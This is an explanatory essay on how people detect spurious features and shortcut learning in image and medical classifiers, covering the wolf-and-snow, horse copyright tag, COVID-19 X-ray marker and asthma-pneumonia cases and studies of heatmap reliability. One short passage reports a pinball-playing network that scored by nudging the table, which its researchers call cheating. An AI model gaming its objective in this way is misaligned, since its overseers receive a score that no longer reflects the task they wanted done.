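The wolf classifier that relied on snow comes from another of the LIME experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

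The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but it mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. They asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, while the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

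The snow experiment is weaker evidence than the newsgroup experiments that anyone can catch a spurious feature, though people often cite it as proof. All the students had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, and the researchers chose them because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. Someone without that background might think snow was a sensible clue, since wolves do live in snowy places. The students also saw the photographs twice, so a second look may explain part of the change. And it is unusually easy to spot the problem in a classifier that uses almost nothing except snow. In later user studies, people missed spurious features that were harder to anticipate.

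### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known shortcut in real photographs arose without anyone planting it. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier that summarises the patterns in many small patches of an image. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test collection of nearly 10,000 photographs, the two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision scores of 81.60% and 80.45%.

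The network's heatmap from layer-wise relevance propagation marked the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the bottom left corner of the picture, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. It no longer recognised the horse in a photograph after they edited the tag out, and it answered "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. Removing the tag from the horse photograph hardly changed the network's prediction.

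This case fits the common-sense view almost perfectly, because the tag is obviously not part of a horse. But common sense is less decisive about features with some real connection to the object. Bach and colleagues thought it made perfect sense for a classifier to recognise trains partly by their rails, yet they treated water as an undesirable clue to boats. Their reason was practical, since a classifier that relies on water will probably miss boats on land, but one that relies on rails could just as easily miss a train in a museum.

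Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a similar case in a network that learned to play a pinball video game. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, and it scored by nudging the table gently enough to avoid a penalty. They say people would consider this cheating, but they also call it a rational choice, because the network was trained only to score highly and the game allowed nudging.

A person also has to look at the right heatmap before common sense can help. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to reduce the work. It computes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks them all to the same size and groups similar ones together. People then look at the groups instead of the individual heatmaps. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, SpRAy found four groups:

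- the horse and its rider
- the tag in upright photographs
- the tag in wide photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

SpRAy needed no human help to form these groups, but a person still had to recognise that two of them were about a tag.

### Labelling features by the thousand

If common sense is enough, many people should be able to check a large model cheaply. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, tried this with a network trained on ImageNet. They called a feature *core* if it was part of the object and *spurious* if it only tended to appear alongside it, such as fingers in pictures of plasters. They used a network whose training included deliberately distorted images because this tends to make internal features easier for people to recognise.

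The network had 2,048 features in its last internal layer. For each class, the researchers selected the five features that contributed most to the class's score, measuring contribution as a feature's average activity times its weight. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated a feature most strongly, each with a heatmap and an altered copy that exaggerated whatever the feature responded to. They also saw a definition of the class and some ordinary pictures of it. Five workers judged whether each feature focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer became the label.

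In 232 classes, with five features each, workers judged 160 of 1,160 features to be spurious. They judged all five to be spurious for three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt). *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes, and workers judged 630 of 5,000 features to be spurious. At least one feature was judged spurious in 357 classes, and all five were in 15 classes. The extension took 137 workers and about 19,200 judgements at ten cents each, or roughly $1,920.

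Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, checked whether these labels were related to models' mistakes. Within each of the 357 classes, they ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the spurious features. The otter ranking, for example, ran from pictures with plenty of water to pictures of otters on land. They then tested 89 models on the ten photographs at each end. Every model was less accurate when the spurious cues were missing, typically by 10 to 30%. Retraining only the last layer of five models on photographs without the cues reduced this gap to less than 5%, but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3%.

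The cues could also lower accuracy when they were present. Models were 54.2% less accurate on pictures of car wheels that showed a lot of the car, presumably because they named the car instead. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used a different method in *Spurious Features Everywhere* and found that a harmful spurious feature alone could make a classifier predict the class.

These results show that models rely on the features workers called spurious, but not that the workers were right, because accuracy would presumably also fall on photographs where a core feature was hard to see. The workers only had to say where each feature was. The researchers had already chosen the relevance standard, which counts anything outside the object as spurious, and applying that standard takes much less knowledge than choosing it.

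Even this simpler question sometimes divided people. Three of five workers thought one feature for the Alpine ibex, a wild mountain goat, focused on the background or the mountain, so the feature was labeled spurious. The other two thought it focused on the animal.

### Features without a familiar meaning

In the newsgroup, wolf and horse cases, the absurd feature was a word or thing that everybody knows. Common sense did much worse when the feature was less familiar. After finding the horse tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues went through the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand and missed another shortcut, which SpRAy later exposed. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain strips of blue sky, which the network learned to use. The researchers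 could easily see that padding has nothing to do with aeroplanes once they knew about the strips, but they hadn't noticed the problem in the heatmaps, perhaps because a patch of blue at the edge of a picture looks like ordinary sky.

Some features can't appear in the explanation. Ribeiro and his co-authors give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". LIME explains a prediction by which patches of the image are present, so it can't explain this one, because sepia affects the whole picture. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss features such as gender or race, which don't occupy a particular place in an image. Wang and colleagues partly got around this by comparing the photographs that activated a feature most with those that activated it least. In a set of celebrity portraits used for classifying hair colour, the people in the first group all seemed to be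 of one race and those in the second of another. A heatmap that marked the face would not have revealed this on its own.

Heatmaps can also highlight the right region when the model relies on the wrong feature within it. *Mask of Truth* reports that this may happen with a model that detects glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. A layperson who sees the expected region highlighted has no reason to object.

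In a 2024 study, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained neural networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where guessing would score 0.5.

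Anyone can see from the task that something is wrong here, because knees don't show what someone eats. People already knew this, so they could dismiss the networks' heatmaps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls spurious. If a network had used the same cues to predict arthritis, people would have welcomed its accuracy and found a heatmap of the knee joint reasonable.

The common-sense view that knees can't reveal beer drinking may be slightly too strong. Knees differ with sex and body weight, and so do drinking habits, so some of the signal could have come from the patients' bodies. But Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, emphasizes differences in X-ray equipment and markers from particular clinics. The algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Efforts to remove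 such cues helped only a little, because when the researchers stopped the algorithm from learning one, it learned another it hadn't used before.

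## The case that domain experts are needed

A radiographer from one of the clinics in the knee study might have recognised the clinic's markers in the X-rays, which a layperson looking at the same heatmaps would probably have missed. Many researchers in medical AI therefore think a model needs an *expert check*, in which people trained in the subject judge the model's features. In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017), a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, described a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, and asked whether it was safe to use on real patients. He answered no, because a "human expert MUST be able to understand and edit model before use".

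The argument is that non-experts can accept spurious features and reject valid ones. If a model detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays, a heatmap that highlights the heart looks sensible to most people, but radiologists don't normally look there for signs of the disease. A "blue-white veil" over a mole sounds like a fault in the photograph, but dermatologists treat it as a sign of melanoma. Someone who knows neither the disease nor how the data were produced can't tell which of these features to reject.

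### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

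This pattern was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers give no figures for this and don't say who worked it out, though two physicians from the original project helped them with the data and the model. A model that learned this pattern and was used to decide whom to admit would rate asthmatics as low-risk and recommend sending them home, without the care that had lowered their death rate.

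The project team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without asthmatics. They rejected the networks anyway, because nobody could tell what else was wrong with them. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

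Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a *generalized additive model*, which is also readable but more flexible. If *p* is the probability of death, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The left side is the *log odds* of death, and β₀ is a baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and the last sum covers a few pairs of features. The model had 46 features and ten pairs, so a doctor could look at all 56 graphs. Its AUC on held-out patients was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), whose models are too complex to read.

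The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. Because the model simply adds its terms together, a doctor can delete this one or redraw it without touching the others. Suppose the asthma term subtracts 0.5 and everything else about a patient gives log odds of −1.5. The predicted risk of death is then:

| Asthma term | Log odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| As learned (−0.5) | −2.0 | 12% |
| Deleted | −1.5 | 18% |
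| Redrawn by an expert (+0.5) | −1.0 | 27% |

If the hospital admits everyone above 15%, this edit decides whether the patient gets a bed.

Held-out accuracy can't show which version is right, because the asthmatics in the held-out data went to intensive care too. The term as learned would probably score best. Choosing between 18% and 27% therefore takes medical knowledge, which is the strongest support this case gives for expert checks. The case is weaker evidence that only an expert could have noticed the problem. Caruana and colleagues call the rule counterintuitive, and plenty of laypeople would also doubt that asthma protects anyone from pneumonia. But a layperson might have dismissed the rule as a fluke, although it accurately reflected how hospitals treated asthmatics. A hospital manager forecasting deaths under existing care would want to keep it.

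The additive model also revealed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and said they would remove or edit the terms if further investigation confirmed this. Risk also jumped at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement, which can change people's health insurance and how readily they see a doctor. The second might mean that doctors treated patients over 85 differently, or it might be an error in the model. Reading the model showed the experts which patterns to investigate, but the paper doesn't establish what caused any of them.

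Expert knowledge can also make a model slightly worse. In the original project, medical experts had divided measurements such as age into clinically meaningful ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) questioned these results because of how the groups had assembled their data. COVID-19 X-rays were scarce, so the groups had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the two sources then predicted the disease perfectly. In an account from the researchers' department at the University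 of Washington (Allen School, 2021), Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" and says it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets".

To test this, they built a similar dataset from 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in a single region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts. They trained a network on each and tested it on both. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the AUCs:

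| Training data | Held-out X-rays, same sources | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, websites and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half its advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs showed the same kind of drop. The Spanish data was no more trustworthy, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

They used two kinds of explanation to find out what the networks had learned. One was a heatmap method called *expected gradients*, which scores pixel *i* of an X-ray *x* as

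φᵢ(*x*) = average of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ

Here *f* is the network's output and *x*′ is a COVID-negative X-ray from the training data. As α goes from 0 to 1, *x*′ turns into *x*, and the method records how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. It averages over many choices of *x*′ and α.

The other method, CycleGAN, compares the two groups of X-rays without examining the classifier. It trains one network, *G*, to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and another, *F*, to do the reverse. Training also requires *F*(*G*(*x*)) to be close to *x*, so that the patient's X-ray stays recognisable. Whatever *G* changes is a difference between the two groups that a classifier could use.

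The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, and CycleGAN made the lungs cloudier to add signs of COVID-19, which matches what radiologists look for. But the heatmaps also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows that journal authors had drawn on the images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. CycleGAN often added or removed the letters. Anyone could tell that a model shouldn't rely on arrows, but it takes some knowledge of radiology to tell that it shouldn't rely on the diaphragm, and some knowledge of how radiographers position patients to guess why the heatmaps highlighted it.

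The researchers then edited X-rays to confirm their findings. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million and divided the odds in the positive image by about 280. The researchers also noticed that patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive images. Moving one negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the odds by about 700. For comparison, they replaced random patches of the same size 1,000 times in each test, and at most four of those replacements had a larger effect. These effects are large, but they come from individual images.

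DeGrave and his co-authors concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Half of that performance disappeared on new data, and part of the rest could have come from shortcuts present in both datasets, such as patient positioning. They didn't measure how much those shortcuts contributed, so "a minority" is a reasonable inference.

Groups that developed earlier COVID-19 models also published heatmaps, but DeGrave's dissertation notes that they showed only one to three each and had not involved domain experts, which probably made the heatmaps harder to interpret. Who assembles a dataset may matter as much. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one particular shortcut. The networks could predict the diagnosis from image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer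 scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. The comparison covered only those two shortcuts, so the three collections could still contain others, such as markers or positioning.

### Dermatologists and altered photographs

DeGrave's group later involved doctors from the start. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes: two academic models, two smartphone apps, and one that imitated the winner of a public competition. Heatmaps work poorly for this task because features such as the number of colours in a mole overlap or spread across the whole picture.

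The researchers used counterfactuals instead. For each classifier, they trained networks to produce two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. They trained the networks to change only what affected the classifier's output. Two blinded dermatologists then independently reviewed thousands of these images in random order. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and described in their own words every difference they noticed.

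The features they described fell into three groups:

- **Medically sound:** darker pigment in the mole, irregular pigment networks, a larger number of colours, and the blue-white veil.
- **Debatable:** brown spots, hair and grooves on the surrounding skin. Brown spots may indicate age or sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guidelines use them for diagnosis. Hair may only show where on the body the mole is.
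- **Almost certainly undesirable:** lighting and colour balance.

To check the last group, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs. A pinker tint made one academic model, DeepDerm, more likely to classify a mole as benign and one of the apps, Scanoma, more likely to classify it as malignant. Different lighting could therefore change a patient's result.

The dermatologists also found that the other academic model, ModelDerm, used the right feature in the wrong direction. On close-up photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a kind of image it had never trained on, darker pigment made the model more likely to classify a mole as harmless. A heatmap that marked the mole would not have revealed this.

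However, a model that agrees with dermatologists is not necessarily more accurate. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which image looked malignant, but some other classifiers were more accurate. In one case, Scanoma wrongly called a benign mole malignant because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy.

Some findings remained ambiguous even to the experts. All five classifiers tended to treat darker surrounding skin as a sign of melanoma. This was most noticeable in the competition-style model, whose training images showed only light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to dim lighting, because the altered images could mix the two. They also acknowledge that human biases may have hidden patterns unique to AI, since the dermatologists could report only what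 they noticed and could describe. Only two dermatologists took part, so it is unclear how far others would have agreed, particularly about the debatable features.

### Chest drains in MedCLIP

Zech and colleagues had warned that a model could identify a collapsed lung from the chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for this shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. In their test data from the NIH, nearly two-thirds of the X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also showed a drain.

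In one study, researchers attached 17 small classifiers to successive stages of MedCLIP's image network, which they left unchanged, to find where it became confident about diagnosing a collapsed lung. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without. This gap is much smaller than that of an earlier model the study cites, which scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. Confidence rose sharply only in the last few stages, which fits earlier findings about shortcuts confined to one spot in the image. On X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung, the classifier was more confident when there was a drain.

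These results are suggestive at best, partly because non-experts labelled the drains on the X-rays of collapsed lungs, and a network trained on those labels marked the remaining X-rays. Of the five problem images that Pedersen and colleagues show, three have a visible drain but are labelled "no drain". They picked these images because they stood out, so three in five is not an error rate. But if many of the "no drain" images contain drains, the real gap could be larger than 0.028. A layperson could have removed one bad image from a second hospital's data, a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

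### Knowledge of the disease and knowledge of the data

"Domain expertise" covers two things here that don't always go together. Knowledge of the disease includes what it does to the body and which signs doctors rely on. Knowledge of the data includes where the records came from, what equipment staff used, how they had already treated the patients, and how they wrote things down. The artefacts in this section differ in which kind of knowledge exposed them:

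| Artefact | Exposed by | What someone had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of death | Disease, then data | Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and hospitals sent asthmatics to intensive care |
| Letters and arrows on COVID-19 X-rays | Data | The positive and negative images came from different sources |
| Shoulder position on COVID-19 X-rays | Both | Shoulders show no sign of COVID-19, and positioning differed between sources |
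| Pink tint in photographs of moles | Disease, then data | Dermatologists don't diagnose from an overall tint, which depends on lighting and cameras |
| Chest drains | Both | Drains treat a collapsed lung, and many of the X-rays date from after treatment |

Interpreting the additive model's graph for heart rate in the pneumonia data depended almost entirely on knowledge of the data. The graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but Caruana and colleagues found that the records had no patients in that range, so the flat line wasn't evidence that heart rate makes no difference there. Staff had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0, as they did for rates they hadn't measured, and 91% of patients had that value. A cardiologist would know that a living patient's heart rate isn't 0, but wouldn't know what the hospital meant by it.

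In clinical speech recordings, the two kinds of knowledge can conflict. Jouaiti and Ma suspected that loudness was a shortcut for detecting dysarthria, although it can also be a symptom. After they equalised the loudness of the recordings, the classifier's F1 score on full recordings barely changed, at 0.83. Its most important features now included variation in a resonance of the voice. A neurologist might well have accepted that explanation, because such variation sounds like a property of disordered speech. But a classifier given only the silent parts of the equalised recordings scored 0.92, so the recordings still contained plenty of information outside the speech that a classifier could use.

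Jouaiti and Ma also checked what was on the recordings. In 85% of the dysarthria recordings, the first second contained no speech, yet that second alone gave an F1 score of 0.82, the same as the full recordings before equalising. In a collection made up entirely of people who stutter, a classifier could tell from silence where the recording took place, with a score of 0.89. This suggests that a model could easily learn the room instead of the disorder. An expert in speech disorders might not have thought to check the silence, while someone who knew only about microphones might overlook that dysarthria affects breathing, which software could classify as silence.

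Written descriptions of the data don't always help detect spurious features. According to the protocol for one set of Parkinson's recordings, everyone was recorded in the same conditions with the same equipment. Yet a classifier using one set of acoustic features scored 0.71 on the silent parts and 0.72 on the full recordings. After the researchers removed background noise, the score on silence fell to 0.54, close to chance. The recordings of patients and healthy people may have differed in some way that the protocol doesn't mention.

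Outsiders may have no description of how a model already on sale was trained. The makers of the two skin-cancer apps, for example, have not published one. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and senior co-author of the audit, suggested in HealthITAnalytics that a classifier might link hair to melanoma because many melanomas in its training photographs were on hairy skin. A dermatologist can recognise that hair is a doubtful clue, but only someone with access to the training photographs can check whether they explain the link.

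Asking for "a domain expert" is therefore too vague. A specialist from another hospital may know the disease thoroughly but know nothing about how the data were produced. This may be one reason clinicians in some trials failed to notice biased models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee ask researchers to publish more about patients, hospitals and image processing so that domain experts can predict where shortcuts are likely. Publishing these details would take little effort and give specialists some of the knowledge they lack.

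Expert review wouldn't help with features that experts can't see. Networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan and race from an X-ray, but clinicians generally can't find the features that make this possible in brain scans, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025). If Alzheimer's disease is more common among the women in a dataset than the men, a model could use sex as a shortcut without any neurologist noticing it in a heatmap. Achara and colleagues look for this by training two more models, one to predict sex and one to predict the disease from data balanced by sex. They rank brain regions by their importance to each model and check whether the suspect model's ranking resembles the sex model's. This works even if nobody can see the feature, as long as someone already suspects that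 the model uses sex.

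## The case that explanations only confirm existing suspicions

Adebayo and colleagues think explanations in general have the same limitation as Achara and colleagues' method. In their view, an explanation can confirm that a model relies on a visible artefact someone already suspects, but it won't reveal one nobody has thought of. Researchers have a similar dispute about sparse autoencoders.

Adebayo and colleagues were trying to resolve a conflict in the literature. Demonstrations such as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them had suggested that explanations were good at detecting shortcuts, but several user studies had found that people struggled to catch a model's faults with them. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that in the successful cases the researchers had often known or suspected the artefact beforehand. They illustrate the harder case, where the user has no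 such suspicion, with an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag, and nobody has told her to look for one.

### Planting a tag, stripes or blur

The researchers built models with known faults to find out what the engineer would see. Each model sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The researchers added an artefact to the training images of one class, which for the hand X-rays was children before puberty. The artefact was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

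A model doesn't necessarily learn an artefact just because it is there, so they measured each model's reliance with a *spurious score*. If *c* is the artefact and *j* is the class it goes with, the score is

P( *f*(*x* with *c* added) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

where *f*(*x*) is the class that the model gives to an image *x* without the artefact. Suppose a model puts 200 untagged X-rays in the older and younger age groups. If pasting the tag onto them moves 180 into the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model *spurious* if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and *normal* if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts in every class. These cut-offs leave out models that rely on an artefact only partly, as the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues probably did.

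They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model in three ways:

- **Known signal:** They gave the spurious model an image with the artefact and compared its heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the artefact. High similarity means that the method works for someone who knows where to look.
- **Cause for concern:** They gave both models an image without the artefact. If the two heatmaps are very similar, a person who sees only such images has no reason to worry about the spurious model.
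- **False alarm:** They gave both models an image with the artefact. If the heatmaps are very similar, the method may cast suspicion on a model that ignores the artefact. A stricter version compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

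### What the explanations revealed

The researchers tried four heatmap methods. One of them, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to an image 50 times and averages how strongly the model's output responds to each pixel. Its results for the tag were:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: spurious model and ideal heatmap | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| False alarm, strict: normal model and ideal heatmap | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
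| False alarm: both models, tag present | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Cause for concern: both models, no tag | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The top row supports the claim that heatmaps can confirm a suspicion, but the row below undermines it. On knees and dogs, SmoothGrad's heatmaps matched the ideal almost as well for normal models, which ignored the tag, as for spurious models, which depended on it. Other methods did somewhat better on hands, where the gap reached 0.21. With the simplest method on dogs, the normal models scored higher (0.76) than the spurious ones (0.71). An engineer who suspected the tag would therefore often see it highlighted whether or not the model depended on it.

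The bottom row is the main numerical evidence that heatmaps won't reveal an unknown tag, but it is hard to interpret. Values of 0.33 to 0.41 are weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two models' heatmaps differed even without the tag. Two normal models trained separately might differ just as much, but the table doesn't include that comparison. Only one of the four methods, guided backpropagation, produced clearly similar heatmaps (0.64 to 0.75).

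This measure also assumes that the engineer never opens an image with the tag. If a share *p* of the images have it and she looks at *n* of them at random, her chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC had a copyright tag, so a random sample of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. An artefact found in one image out of a hundred would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample that size. The engineer would therefore probably see a common artefact, and the difficulty would be realising that it matters.

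Blur was harder to detect even for someone who knew about it. In the main comparison, the known-signal values ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks. These figures are less certain than those for the tag, because another table in the appendix appears to make the same comparison on hands and gives 0.49 to 0.92.

A radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors examine to judge bone age, and the researchers used concept activation (TCAV) to test whether the models relied on them. When they added the tag or the stripes to the list of concepts, TCAV detected the spurious models' reliance on that signal. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps, but it was less reliable at detecting blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models.

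Software can generate the concepts, without a person supplying them, by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. Adebayo and colleagues tried the first step, segmentation. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Ranking training examples also depended on choosing the right image. If the engineer asked about an X-ray with a tag, the top-ranked training images for a spurious model tended to have tags too. But some researchers judge these rankings by how many of the top images belong to the same class as the image being explained. That number was higher when the model was spurious, so relying on it could make someone more confident in the worse model.

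Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise choosing an image that contains the suspected artefact and explaining the model's score for the class associated with that artefact. This is a sensible way to test a suspicion, but people can only do it if they already suspect a particular artefact.

### Two hundred people and a bad dog classifier

Similarity scores don't show what people would notice, so the researchers also ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Participants examined classifiers of dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

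| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method was effective without a warning and only concept activation was effective with one. It was the only method that lowered the spurious model's median rating to 2, a clear rejection.

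This summary leaves out a partial success. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a 4, while people who saw any of the three types of explanation gave it a 3, and each difference was statistically significant. The influential examples seem to have caused general doubt, because they lowered the rating of the normal model too. But people who saw heatmaps or concept scores still gave the normal model a 4, so those explanations made them more cautious about the spurious model specifically, although a rating of 3 is far from low enough to stop anyone from using it.

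A person can give a model a low rating out of vague unease, without having found the artefact. People may also rate a model highly despite knowing its flaws. In the pilot for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking people to name the features that a model uses is a better test of detection.

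### Information that people can't see

In a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) suggested that some post-hoc explanations may be effective. They asked whether explanations contain any trace of an unknown artefact, whether or not people can see that trace.

For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained another network, the detector, to classify which kind of model a single explanation came from, using labelled explanations from 70 models of each kind. The *explainer divergence score* is the detector's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would score 0.5.

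The idea comes from information theory. A perfect detector's average loss, measured in bits, would be

1 − *D*

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from the two kinds of model. If the explanations are no different, *D* is 0 and the detector is guessing at a coin toss, which costs it one bit. If they never overlap, *D* is 1 and the loss is 0. Real detectors fell too far short of this ideal for their loss to be a good estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy.

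With heatmaps, the detector was right 99 to 100% of the time on pictures of simple three-dimensional objects and 72 to 83% of the time on flat shapes. Across the two sets of pictures, it was right 68 to 89% of the time with influential examples and 57 to 74% with concepts. Its accuracy with heatmaps was still at least 98% on three-dimensional pictures that had no artefact and didn't belong to the class that the artefact went with. This was the most surprising result, because Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person. They didn't run a study to check that people would miss the difference.

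These results show that an explanation can contain more information than people get out of it. They are weaker evidence that anyone could use an explanation to discover an unknown artefact, because the detector was trained on 70 models that relied on the same artefact it was looking for. To build a detector like this for a real X-ray model, a developer would have to think of the artefact first in order to plant it in a training set. A more convincing test would be to train the detector on models that rely on squares and see whether it recognises models that rely on stripes.

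Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the earlier measures. They made up heatmaps for a toy task and scored them on the known-signal measure. Perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. Real heatmaps are not pure noise, but the example suggests that the similarity index can be high for reasons unrelated to the artefact. This weakens Adebayo and colleagues' evidence on both sides, including the evidence for false alarms.

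### Peekies and Stretchies

Sixt and colleagues asked whether explanations help people more than looking at a model's answers does. People often discover real biases without explanations of the model. For example, Twitter users discovered that the site's photo-cropping software favoured white people.

The study used computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that nobody had prior knowledge of them. The animals differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. The researchers also distributed two other features unevenly between them. Stretchies tended to have bodies made of rounder blocks, and colour varied too. When the legs were ambiguous, block shape added no information, but colour did, since a red animal was more likely to be a Stretchy and a blue one a Peeky.

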